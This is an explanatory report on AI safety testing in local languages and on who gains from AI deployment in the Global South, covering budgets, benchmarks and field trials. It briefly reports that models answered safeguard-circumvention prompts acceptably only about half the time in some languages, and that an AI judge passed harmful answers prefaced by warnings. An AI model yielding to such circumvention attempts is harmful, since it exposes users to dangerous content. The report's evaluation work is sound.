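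The institute is part of India's national AI mission, whose budget has shrunk. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government first set aside 2,000 crore rupees for the financial year 2025-26, cut this to 800 crore, and budgeted 1,000 crore, or roughly $110 million, for 2026-27. Even with the small amount spent in 2024-25, these three years account for less than a fifth of the mission's planned five-year budget. Most of the money so far seems to have gone into computing subsidies, more than 85 percent of which went to Indian developers of generative models. The forerunner of Britain's institute began with £100 million, according to Cliffipedia's *AI Safety Institute*, about as much as India budgeted for its whole mission in 2026-27.

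Eswatini, a kingdom of little more than a million people, opened an AI Safety and Standards Centre on 27 October 2026. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre's testing laboratory is only a proposal, and that it cannot certify anything until it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The centre will begin by modernising the national standards authority's operations, partly with an AI platform. It plans to draw on two international standards for managing AI and its risks. An auditor can use these to check whether a bank has sound procedures, but not how well the bank's chatbot understands siSwati.

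South Africa could support a stronger institute, given its universities and national supercomputing centre. Its withdrawn draft AI policy included a safety research institute, and the redraft is months late. Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reports that the redraft should reach the cabinet by March 2027 and open for public comment only after that.

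## Testing AI in local languages and settings

To find out whether a bank's chatbot understands siSwati, an auditor has to ask it questions in siSwati and have speakers judge the answers. For many languages, hardly any such questions exist. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one published test. Buyers then have to rely on English scores, which can be very misleading about how well a model will work in other languages.

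### Why English scores mislead

Most African languages have very little text for AI models to learn from. FineWeb-2, a widely used training dataset, holds more than four billion web documents in languages other than English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), produced for the African research network Masakhane, found that African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of the dataset, compared with 13.3 percent for Russian alone.

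Models also split text in African languages into more tokens than the same text in English, which makes it more expensive to process. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Swahili needs 1.3 to 2 times as many tokens as English, depending on the model. Amharic needs 2.5 times as many with Gemma 4 and 9.7 times as many with Llama 3.1, the lowest and highest ratios reported. At the same price per token, an Ethiopian ministry would pay almost four times as much with Llama 3.1 as with Gemma 4 for the same answer.

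Safety research has concentrated on English too. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may refuse it in another language but still answer part of it.

Literal translation causes a different kind of failure. *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (Digital Watch, 2026) records an example from Malawi that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at an event in February 2026. A pregnant woman writes that her waters have broken, but the literal English translation is that she has "thrown away water". She should go to a health facility, and a model that relies on the literal translation misses the emergency.

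Even a perfectly translated test can test the wrong thing. Bhatia and colleagues point out that a health test written for a Western country may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. When safety institutes tested models together in 2025, one prompt was a request for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team was judging answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so there was no copyright to infringe. A language can also vary within a country. Chenai Chair, who directs Masakhane's language hub, told the February event that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak quite different kinds of Kiswahili.

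### Building a local test

In a hypothetical example, Malawi's health ministry wants to buy an AI service that advises pregnant women in Chichewa, a widely spoken local language. The ministry first has to choose a task narrow enough to test. "Gives good health advice" is too vague, but a nurse can check whether the service tells women with an emergency to go to a clinic at once.

Native speakers then write the messages, preferably with people who know how patients talk. For Samiksha, an Indian test suite, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long they want answers to be. Starting from machine translation saves less work than expected. The Canadian team's Cantonese drafts kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

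The ministry also needs to test the model on enough messages. If the model handles all 40 emergencies in a test correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 7 percent. This estimate comes from a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases. For the ministry to be fairly sure the rate is below 1 percent, the model must handle about 300 emergencies without a miss.

The scoring rule can decide which model wins. Two models answer 200 messages, of which 40 describe emergencies:

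| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 200 | 190 | 180 |
| Emergencies missed out of 40 | 8 | 1 |
| False alarms out of 160 | 2 | 19 |

Model A has the better overall score, but the ministry should buy model B because it misses fewer emergencies, and a missed emergency does far more harm than a wasted trip to the clinic. The ministry should therefore set a separate limit on missed emergencies before it sees any results.

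Two nurses should rate each answer independently, and the ministry should measure how often they agree. Suppose they agree on 180 of the 200 answers, and each nurse rejects 20. They agree 90 percent of the time, but two people who each accept nine answers in ten would agree 82 percent of the time by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Of the 30 answers that at least one nurse rejected, both rejected only 10. The scoring rule is probably unclear, and the nurses need to discuss the 20 answers they disagreed on before anyone relies on the result.

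Finally, the test result has to affect the purchase. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called public purchasing a "really important lever" at the February event. Such a lever is needed because, according to Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, companies face "no penalty of not being safe". The ministry could put the limit on missed emergencies into the contract, repeat the test after every model update and withhold payment if the model fails. It should also keep the test questions secret. The Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026) also wants safety claims to come with failure rates by language and gender, which would help a ministry draw up a shortlist before it pays for its own test.

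A purchasing rule works only if the supplier wants the contract and some product can meet the rule's standard. A large developer may not improve its product's Chichewa for Malawi's business alone, and a ministry that sets the standard too high may end up with no service.

### Safety across ten languages

The first large joint test of AI in local languages took place in 2025, under the international network of safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. The institutes started from 699 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Translation produced more than 6,000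 new prompts, although some languages covered only part of the set. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Another AI model and speakers of each language judged the answers.

The human raters accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Both models were weakest against deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model responded acceptably to such attempts only about half the time. Japan and South Korea are rich and their languages have plenty of text, so scarce training data cannot fully explain this weakness. On privacy, answers in English did worse than those in the other languages.

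For a buyer in Kenya, the choice of model mattered more than the average language gap, since the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili on the same type of harm. In Kiswahili, the models also more often repeated the question, answered a different one or switched to English.

The AI judge disagreed with the human raters on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and the rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Four Korean reviewers also disagreed significantly with each other in several cases, and one sometimes changed their own verdict on a second reading. The Korean team proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with grades.

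The results are only indicative. The institutes used a single run for each language and few raters, and both models are now old.

In July 2025, the institutes moved on to testing AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. They translated the tasks into eight languages and added Hindi, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some of the languages that most need cheap, automated testing are therefore those where it is least trustworthy.

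### Accuracy in African languages

A model may answer a question in Yoruba incorrectly because it handles the language poorly or because it never learned the fact. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests for both causes. Specialists at a Nigerian university wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in all five languages, for a total of 1,500 items per model. If a model gives the correct British figure in English but not in Yoruba, the language is the problem. If it gets a Nigerian figure wrong in every language, it probably never learned the figure.

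The table gives the percentage of correct answers about Nigeria.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| N-ATLaS (adapted to Nigerian languages) | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
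| AfroLlama-V1 (adapted to African languages) | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The eight models scored low on questions about Nigeria mostly because they lacked knowledge of the country. In English, they averaged about 50 percent on questions about Britain and the United States but only 20 percent on questions about Nigeria. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by a further 9 points on questions about Nigeria, and by 22 to 24 points on those about Britain and the United States, where the models had more knowledge to begin with. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the averages by less than two points.

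With 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two languages for one model means little. A single survey report is the source of 81 of the Nigerian answers, and Claude Opus 5 was the only judge of the models' answers, including its own. These limitations could not plausibly produce a gap of 30 points.

The result is also narrower than it sounds. On English questions about all 54 African countries, the best model tested scored 96 percent on culture and 98 percent on politics, but 26 percent on statistics. Afri-MCQA, an earlier test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, found that language was the main obstacle. The two findings are consistent because models are trained on a lot of text about African culture and little from African statistical offices. A ministry can supply its own statistics to a model with each question, which is much easier than training the model to understand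 Yoruba.

The three large open-weight models in the table, Qwen3, Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5, were 67 to 88 percent less accurate in Yoruba than in English, while the three closed models were 14 to 35 percent less accurate. Newer open models may do better, but a ministry that keeps one as a substitute in case its access to a closed model is cut off should test it in the languages its callers speak.

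Local adaptation did not close the gap either. N-ATLaS was trained on as much Igbo as Hausa, and its developers' own raters preferred its Igbo to its Yoruba, but it answered only 6 percent of the Igbo questions correctly. Fluency and accuracy therefore need separate tests. Both adapted models are very small, so the result is weak evidence of what a large national model could do.

Broader tests also show gaps in ordinary skills. AfroBench-Lite covers seven tasks, such as mathematics, reading and translation, in 14 African languages. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, an older model, averaged 81 percent in English and 67 percent in the African languages, while the open-weight Gemma 3 fell from 79.5 to 52.6 percent.

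In August 2026, AI agents still did worse in other languages than in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested seven agents in ten languages and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. The agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower than in English, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. Machines did most of the translation and experts only partly checked it, so some of the gap may come from badly translated tasks.

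### Who controls the tests

Kenya's role in the joint tests has grown. In the first 2025 exercise its staff rated Kiswahili answers, and in the second they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues, who coded every institute's role in three exercises, found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of them. They found none for Canada either, so poverty cannot fully explain the division of work. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

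Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers often designed the test but depended on outsiders for computing time or access to models, and in those cases they were at most partially independent. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. But the dependence is also a practical problem. The IrokoBench benchmark, for example, relied on five short-term sources of computing, each with its own application. None of the twelve projects had a permanent team with its own computing power and several years of funding.

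Computing for AI tests can be cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, used about 20 chip-hours for a speech recognition study, which would have cost less than $100 at 2025 rental prices. A Barcelona team used a single consumer graphics card to test a tool for reading fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, while the African co-authors supplied the images. For tests of this size, the cost of chips is a smaller obstacle than the lack of a permanent team and of the right to decide what to test. Large tests of frontier models cost more, and testers need the developer's permission to look inside the model.

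### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five organisations launched a network to test AI in local languages and settings on 20 February 2026, during India's AI summit. The founders were the Global Center on AI Governance, an African research body; Digital Futures Lab; the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian university IIT Madras; the Brazilian institute ITS Rio; and the International Innovation Corps. Aneja argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon, and that civil society groups see problems in daily use that laboratory tests miss.

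She announced five projects for the following year:

- tests of how well AI works in many languages, with partners including the Collective Intelligence Project
- a classification of harms related to gender, as a basis for recording incidents
- guidance on public purchasing
- better evaluation methods, beginning with the effects of AI on labour markets
- a study of whether AI tools for health information serve doctors and other clinicians

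Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called the network "timely but also late". He asked for regional branches, a yearly exercise to find models' weaknesses and a safety report from the Global South.

Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), a newsletter from about the start of June, announced that the network aims to publish the first edition of the report before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. The network had also sent the UN's AI dialogue a submission asking for independent evaluation and for tests designed around local conditions. The newsletter announced no finished test or purchasing guide. Little more than three months had passed since the launch, which is a short time to build either, and Aneja's year runs until February 2027. But a purchasing guide would help a ministry with a contract to sign more than another report on risks would.

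### What companies promised in New Delhi

The day before the launch, AI companies at the summit had endorsed two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the participants, alongside global companies. Microsoft also signed.

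Under the first promise, the companies will publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Governments could use these findings to judge the effects on jobs and skills. The second promise is to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures. It includes work on tests for underrepresented languages, according to The Sunday Guardian. Companies can choose their own tools and methods, as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes, so their scores may not be comparable even if they all keep the promise.

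There is little evidence that the promises have been kept. Researchers at Meta and Amazon have published multilingual results of the kind the second promise calls for, in *OmnilingualGAIA2* and *NaijaFacts*, but these are research papers on agents' skills and factual recall. A health ministry would need more routine reporting, such as safety and accuracy scores by language for each new model on the day of its release.

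Bhatia and colleagues, writing in April, welcomed the second promise as a "massive step forward" but feared it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities that helped with a test what has changed. They also want outsiders to be able to test models without fear of legal threats and without the developer choosing who may do it. Independent access would probably help most, because a company that tests its own models has little reason to publish a bad score in a language such as Hausa.

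### Too many languages and too many networks

At the launch, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, raised the hardest practical problem, which is scale. Careful work with communities, as in Samiksha, suits a single use in a few languages, but Microsoft would like to do the same for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings, and to repeat the tests as models change. Crampton presented scale as a problem to solve, but a company could also use it as a reason to do very little.

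Testing seems manageable for the larger languages, by a rough estimate. Masakhane is building datasets for 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. If a group of companies tested five public services in each of the 50, with 200 questions per service, it would need 50,000 questions. At ten minutes a question, native speakers would need about 8,300 hours to write them. If two people then spent two minutes each on every answer, one round of rating would take about 3,300 hours. Rating four models four times a year would take about 53,000 hours, or roughly 30 full-time jobs. These times are invented, and managers and training would add to them. Microsoft plans to invest $50 billion in infrastructure across the Global South by 2030 and could pay for all of this alone.

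Most of that cost is for rating, which must be repeated for every new model, so companies will want to leave it to AI judges. A reasonable compromise is to have people rate a sample and all the borderline cases, which Vij and colleagues suggest flagging automatically.

Azime and colleagues sort languages by their readiness for safety tests. Nearly all of the roughly 1,950 African languages outside a translation dataset that covers 57 fall into the lowest group, "foundational support needed". The criteria include the amount of text, models' test scores, the number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has an AI policy. The ranking is a sensible way to find where a test is easiest to build, but it is a poor guide to urgency, because a clinic may already be using a chatbot in a language in the lowest group. Testing should prioritise languages in which people already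 use AI, and it is fair to ask a company that sells a service in a small language to pay for a test in it.

Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at IIT Madras co-founded the network, pointed to an African network, a Chinese one and a UN one with similar aims, and wondered how many of them the Gates Foundation would want to fund. Having four secretariats compete for the same grants would be wasteful, particularly when most evaluation projects already depend on a succession of short grants.

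Duplicate tests are less of a problem than duplicate networks, because different tests can reveal different causes of error. A ministry that had only Afri-MCQA might conclude that better translation would fix most errors, while one that had only *NaijaFacts* might ignore translation. Ravindran's remedy for duplicate networks was for them to choose problems that countries can solve only together. A shared test in Hausa, which people speak in both Nigeria and Niger, would qualify. Each country could replace the questions that depend on local clinics and laws with its own.

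## Equitable deployment: who uses AI and who gains

A chatbot can pass every test in Hausa and still be useless to a Hausa speaker who has no smartphone. "Equitable deployment", the usual phrase for spreading the benefits of AI fairly, runs together five questions:

- Is the system available to poorer people, at a price they can pay?
- Do they use it?
- Does it work?
- Who gains from it?
- Who bears the errors and losses?

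A trial with small businesses in Kenya shows why the questions of who uses AI and who gains from it need separate answers. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. Over five months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15 percent from it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

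Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. For example, a struggling shop that follows generic advice to cut prices can end up selling more at a loss.

Suppose that one shop earns $200 a month and another earns $100, and that the adviser changes their earnings by those percentages. The stronger shop now earns $230 and the weaker one $92. Together they earn $322 instead of $300, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would report a gain of 7 percent. But the gap between them has grown from $100 to $138, and the poorer owner would have been better off without the adviser. (The earnings are invented.)

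The exact percentages are uncertain because splitting the 640 firms into stronger and weaker ones leaves small groups. The World Bank describes the adviser as a success that failed only the less profitable businesses. That description is too generous, because the trial found no clear average effect.

Large user numbers can hide the same problem. M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile money service, used AI credit scoring to target 18 million people who had no bank account. That number doesn't show how many could repay their loans. The World Bank warns that such scoring can repeat old biases, and that lenders may use it to exploit customers' weaknesses.

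### Who uses AI

The most recent figures for many countries come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft published the 2025 figures in *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and those for early 2026 in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026.

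| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide. The gap is growing in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI as those in the South in early 2025, and 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026. Use is growing at about the same proportional rate in both groups, but the South started from a lower base, so if this continues, the gap in points will keep growing until the North begins to run out of new users.

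Microsoft bases the estimates on its own usage data and adjusts them for factors such as the mix of devices in each country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The estimates also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it every day. The averages hide large differences between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4 percent in Thailand, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

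The gap between income groups is much larger. The World Bank estimates that nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025. The share was 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group, 4.7 percent in the group below it and just 0.7 percent where incomes are lowest. Only 23 percent of people in low-income countries are online, so about one in 600 people there used ChatGPT, compared with almost one in four in high-income countries.

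The data are old, leave out every other chatbot, undercount China and probably overcount rich countries, where one person may connect from several devices. But these faults could hardly explain a gap that large.

Part of the gap reflects the work people do, since a chatbot is more useful to an accountant than to a bricklayer. The World Bank calculates that jobs in high-income countries are about three times as exposed to AI as those in low-income countries, meaning AI could do or assist with more of their tasks. But internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT, so most of the gap must have other causes.

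The gap is smaller among businesses. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and found that about 20 percent had recently used a chatbot in their work, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Among firms with fewer than 20 workers, the figures were 17 and 24 percent. The relative gap was wider for AI agents and automated workflows, which were used by 10 percent of firms in the six countries and 24 percent of American firms. In Nigeria, even among firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21 percent used some form of AI.

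The survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the survey provides little information about how most people there earn a living.

### What holds adoption back

*Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report by Kapur and Rosenberg for the American think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. It concludes that AI spreads when it fits the systems people already work with, and that this fit matters more than the model's capability or benchmark scores. Engineers alone cannot provide this fit, because it also depends on institutions and social habits.

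Kapur and Rosenberg report that developers who lack money and connections have built cheaper designs, added computing power in small units, run AI on local devices and collected data together with the people it describes. They think richer countries could learn from these methods. They also find that gaps in adoption add up for groups that are already excluded, particularly women.

Interviews and case studies are useful for finding obstacles but cannot measure how much each one matters. The firms in the World Bank survey gave more ordinary reasons for not using AI, mainly that they didn't know enough about it and that it cost too much. Informing firms may be fairly cheap. In a study of start-ups in middle-income and high-income countries, telling firms how others in their training programme had used AI raised adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled revenues. But start-ups that get into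 such programmes are unusually ambitious, and a market trader might respond differently.

Some obstacles are much more expensive to remove. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack a dependable internet connection. Advice about AI will not help teachers in schools without reliable power or internet.

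Kapur and Rosenberg probably understate the importance of model capability. Where models handle the local language badly, as they still do in much of Africa, a better model is part of what users need. Their point is stronger for English-speaking professionals, such as the clinicians in Nairobi who have taken part in two large studies.

Women's use of AI is hard to study because women who are already online are the easiest to survey. The Cherie Blair Foundation's *Adopted not embedded* reports, from a survey of 3,072 respondents in 66 low- and middle-income countries, that AI already brings value to many women who run businesses. All the respondents were active online and nearly two thirds had education beyond secondary school, so the results describe what AI does for women who have already overcome the biggest obstacles.

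### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a doctor's degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing, but can then ignore it. In both studies, the tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now well out of date.

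The earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits from the first months of 2025 at 15 clinics where Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing who had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

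OpenAI funded the study, chose the doctors on the panel and supplied several of the co-authors. The panel judged only the notes, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes could look more careful without treating anyone better. When Penda phoned the patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the other patients said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

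The second study tested whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main measure was treatment failure, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others.

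Those raw rates can mislead because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. But the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients recover. A small benefit is still possible, though a large one is unlikely.

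The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The error rates in the first imply that doctors found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without AI, yet only about 2 percent of patients in the second had a treatment failure. Most people who visit a clinic with a fever or a cough get better whatever diagnosis the officer records, so a tool can prevent many errors without changing outcomes much within two weeks. A 14-day trial could also easily miss benefits that take longer to appear. For example, Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant.

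A better model might not have changed the result much, because clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and considered 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

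Penda had already had this problem in the earlier study. During the first month, clinicians with the tool resolved only slightly more of the serious problems than those without it. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers, after which they acted on the warnings far more often. In the later trial, nobody added incentives to use the tool.

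The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. This may not be a net saving, because the four cents cover only the model, not the electronic records, software work or coaching. No serious harm in the trial was traceable to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Who gained is harder to establish. Most Penda clinics serve low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, but insurance paid for 56 percent of the visits in the earlier study, and every patient had been able to reach a clinic with electronic records. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in places with lower standards of care, but such places are also less likely to have the records that the tool reads or a manager with time to coach staff.

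### After-school tutoring in Benin City

First-year senior secondary pupils in Benin City, Nigeria, used Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4, to practise English in 12 after-school sessions over six weeks. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), compared them with pupils in the same year whom a lottery had left out of the programme. According to ICTworks, teachers guided the pupils as they worked and led a short reflection at the end of each session.

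The programme raised scores on the final test by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are). But the test included questions on AI and digital skills, which pupils would almost certainly learn by using a chatbot for six weeks. On English alone, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, which is substantial for six weeks. It would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59 percent of it.

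News reports made the gain sound larger. In *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks*, Jaiyeola put it at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That conversion implies that a normal school year adds at most about 0.2 standard deviations, so the figure is large partly because pupils learn little in a normal year, and it doesn't mean that they covered two years of lessons.

San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the data and code for *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* and reproduced every result. This rules out calculation errors, but it is not a second trial with new pupils. The pupils also took the test soon after the last session, so nobody knows how much they remembered a year later.

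A bigger problem is that the programme combined extra lessons, a teacher, a computer and a chatbot, and the comparison group got none of these. The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much the chatbot added. Measuring that would have required a third group with a teacher and no AI. Testing the whole package suits a school deciding whether to run the programme, but the result is little help to a parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot alone.

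De Simone and colleagues also found that girls gained more than boys, and that pupils who started with better marks gained more than weaker pupils, so the programme widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. The weaker pupils still gained, unlike the struggling shop owners in Kenya, perhaps because a teacher was there to help them use the chatbot's answers.

### Call centres and other outsourced work

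Companies in rich countries send customer calls, bookkeeping and similar office work to developing countries, where wages are lower. The Philippines depends on this business more than most. The World Bank counts about 1.3 million workers in the Philippine industry. *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, from the trade site Outsource Accelerator, gives 2 million. The two figures probably cover different jobs.

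Outsource Accelerator reports that employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, growing by an average of 7 to 8 percent a year, while large American companies cut thousands of customer support jobs at home. Both can be true if these companies are moving some of the remaining work to the Philippines.

But growth since 2016 is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and many of the new jobs may have come before then. A site that advertises savings of up to 70 percent on staff also has an interest in reporting that outsourcing is thriving. The World Bank finds that generative AI is already reshaping jobs in South Asia, especially in firms with global connections.

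Economists who expect the industry to keep growing often cite the nineteenth-century idea that people may use more of something once it becomes cheaper to produce. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents, and AI lets each handle 25 percent more calls. Eighty agents can now do the same work. If lower prices bring in 25 percent more calls, all 100 agents keep their jobs, but if calls rise by only 10 percent, 12 agents lose theirs.

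The extra calls can come from new demand or from call centres elsewhere. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily once AI reduces language barriers. An earlier translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. This is good reason to expect work to move abroad, but not necessarily to the Philippines, because the same tools could let countries with fewer fluent English speakers compete for it. Any such shift will also end once the rich countries' call centres have closed.

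According to Fortune, the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky instead thinks the industry survives because AI is not yet good enough to replace it. If he is right, the jobs are safe only until the models improve. The models of late 2026 are much better than those most call centres installed.

Across all jobs, developing countries face less risk of automation at first. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of their jobs at risk, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries noticeably more productive. Employment in these countries has so far grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But the jobs at risk are often among the better-paid ones, and most of the outsourced work is in a few cities. A dismissed outsourcing worker in Manila may also have no unemployment insurance, since social insurance covers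 few people in most developing countries. The savings from automating outsourced work go largely to foreign clients and their customers.

Counting dismissals would understate the harm, because a call centre can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. The loss then falls on school leavers who would have taken the jobs. The available totals do not show how many of them found other work.

### Conditions that recur, and thin evidence

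The programmes in the Nairobi clinics and Benin City classrooms brought AI to their users. Penda built its tool into records that clinicians already had to fill in, and the Nigerian programme gave pupils a time and a place to use Copilot. An earlier version of Penda's tool worked only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. The later version checked every visit automatically. Neither patients nor pupils had to pay for a subscription.

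Both projects also relied on someone who could judge the model's advice. The Nigerian pupils had a teacher with them, and the clinical officers had some medical training and, in the earlier study, a coach. The Kenyan shop owners had to judge the advice alone, and those who most needed help lost money. This suggests but does not prove that poor users need human support as well as access, because the trials also differed in task, country and measure of success. The best direct evidence is the change at Penda after coaching began, but clinicians were gaining experience with the tool at the same time, which may explain part of the change.

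That makes the human support worth paying for, but a hurried government will be tempted to cut it because a coach needs a salary, while a model costs a few cents per patient. If a ministry buys the software for every clinic and leaves out the coaching, its results will probably be closer to those of Penda's first month.

There is much less evidence on farming. The World Bank presents AI as a way to relieve the shortage of extension agents, the advisers who visit farms. Some of the businesses in the Kenyan trial were farms, but the trial measured revenue and profit, not harvests. Farm advice also carries a risk that tutoring does not, because a family that plants at the wrong time can lose a year's income.

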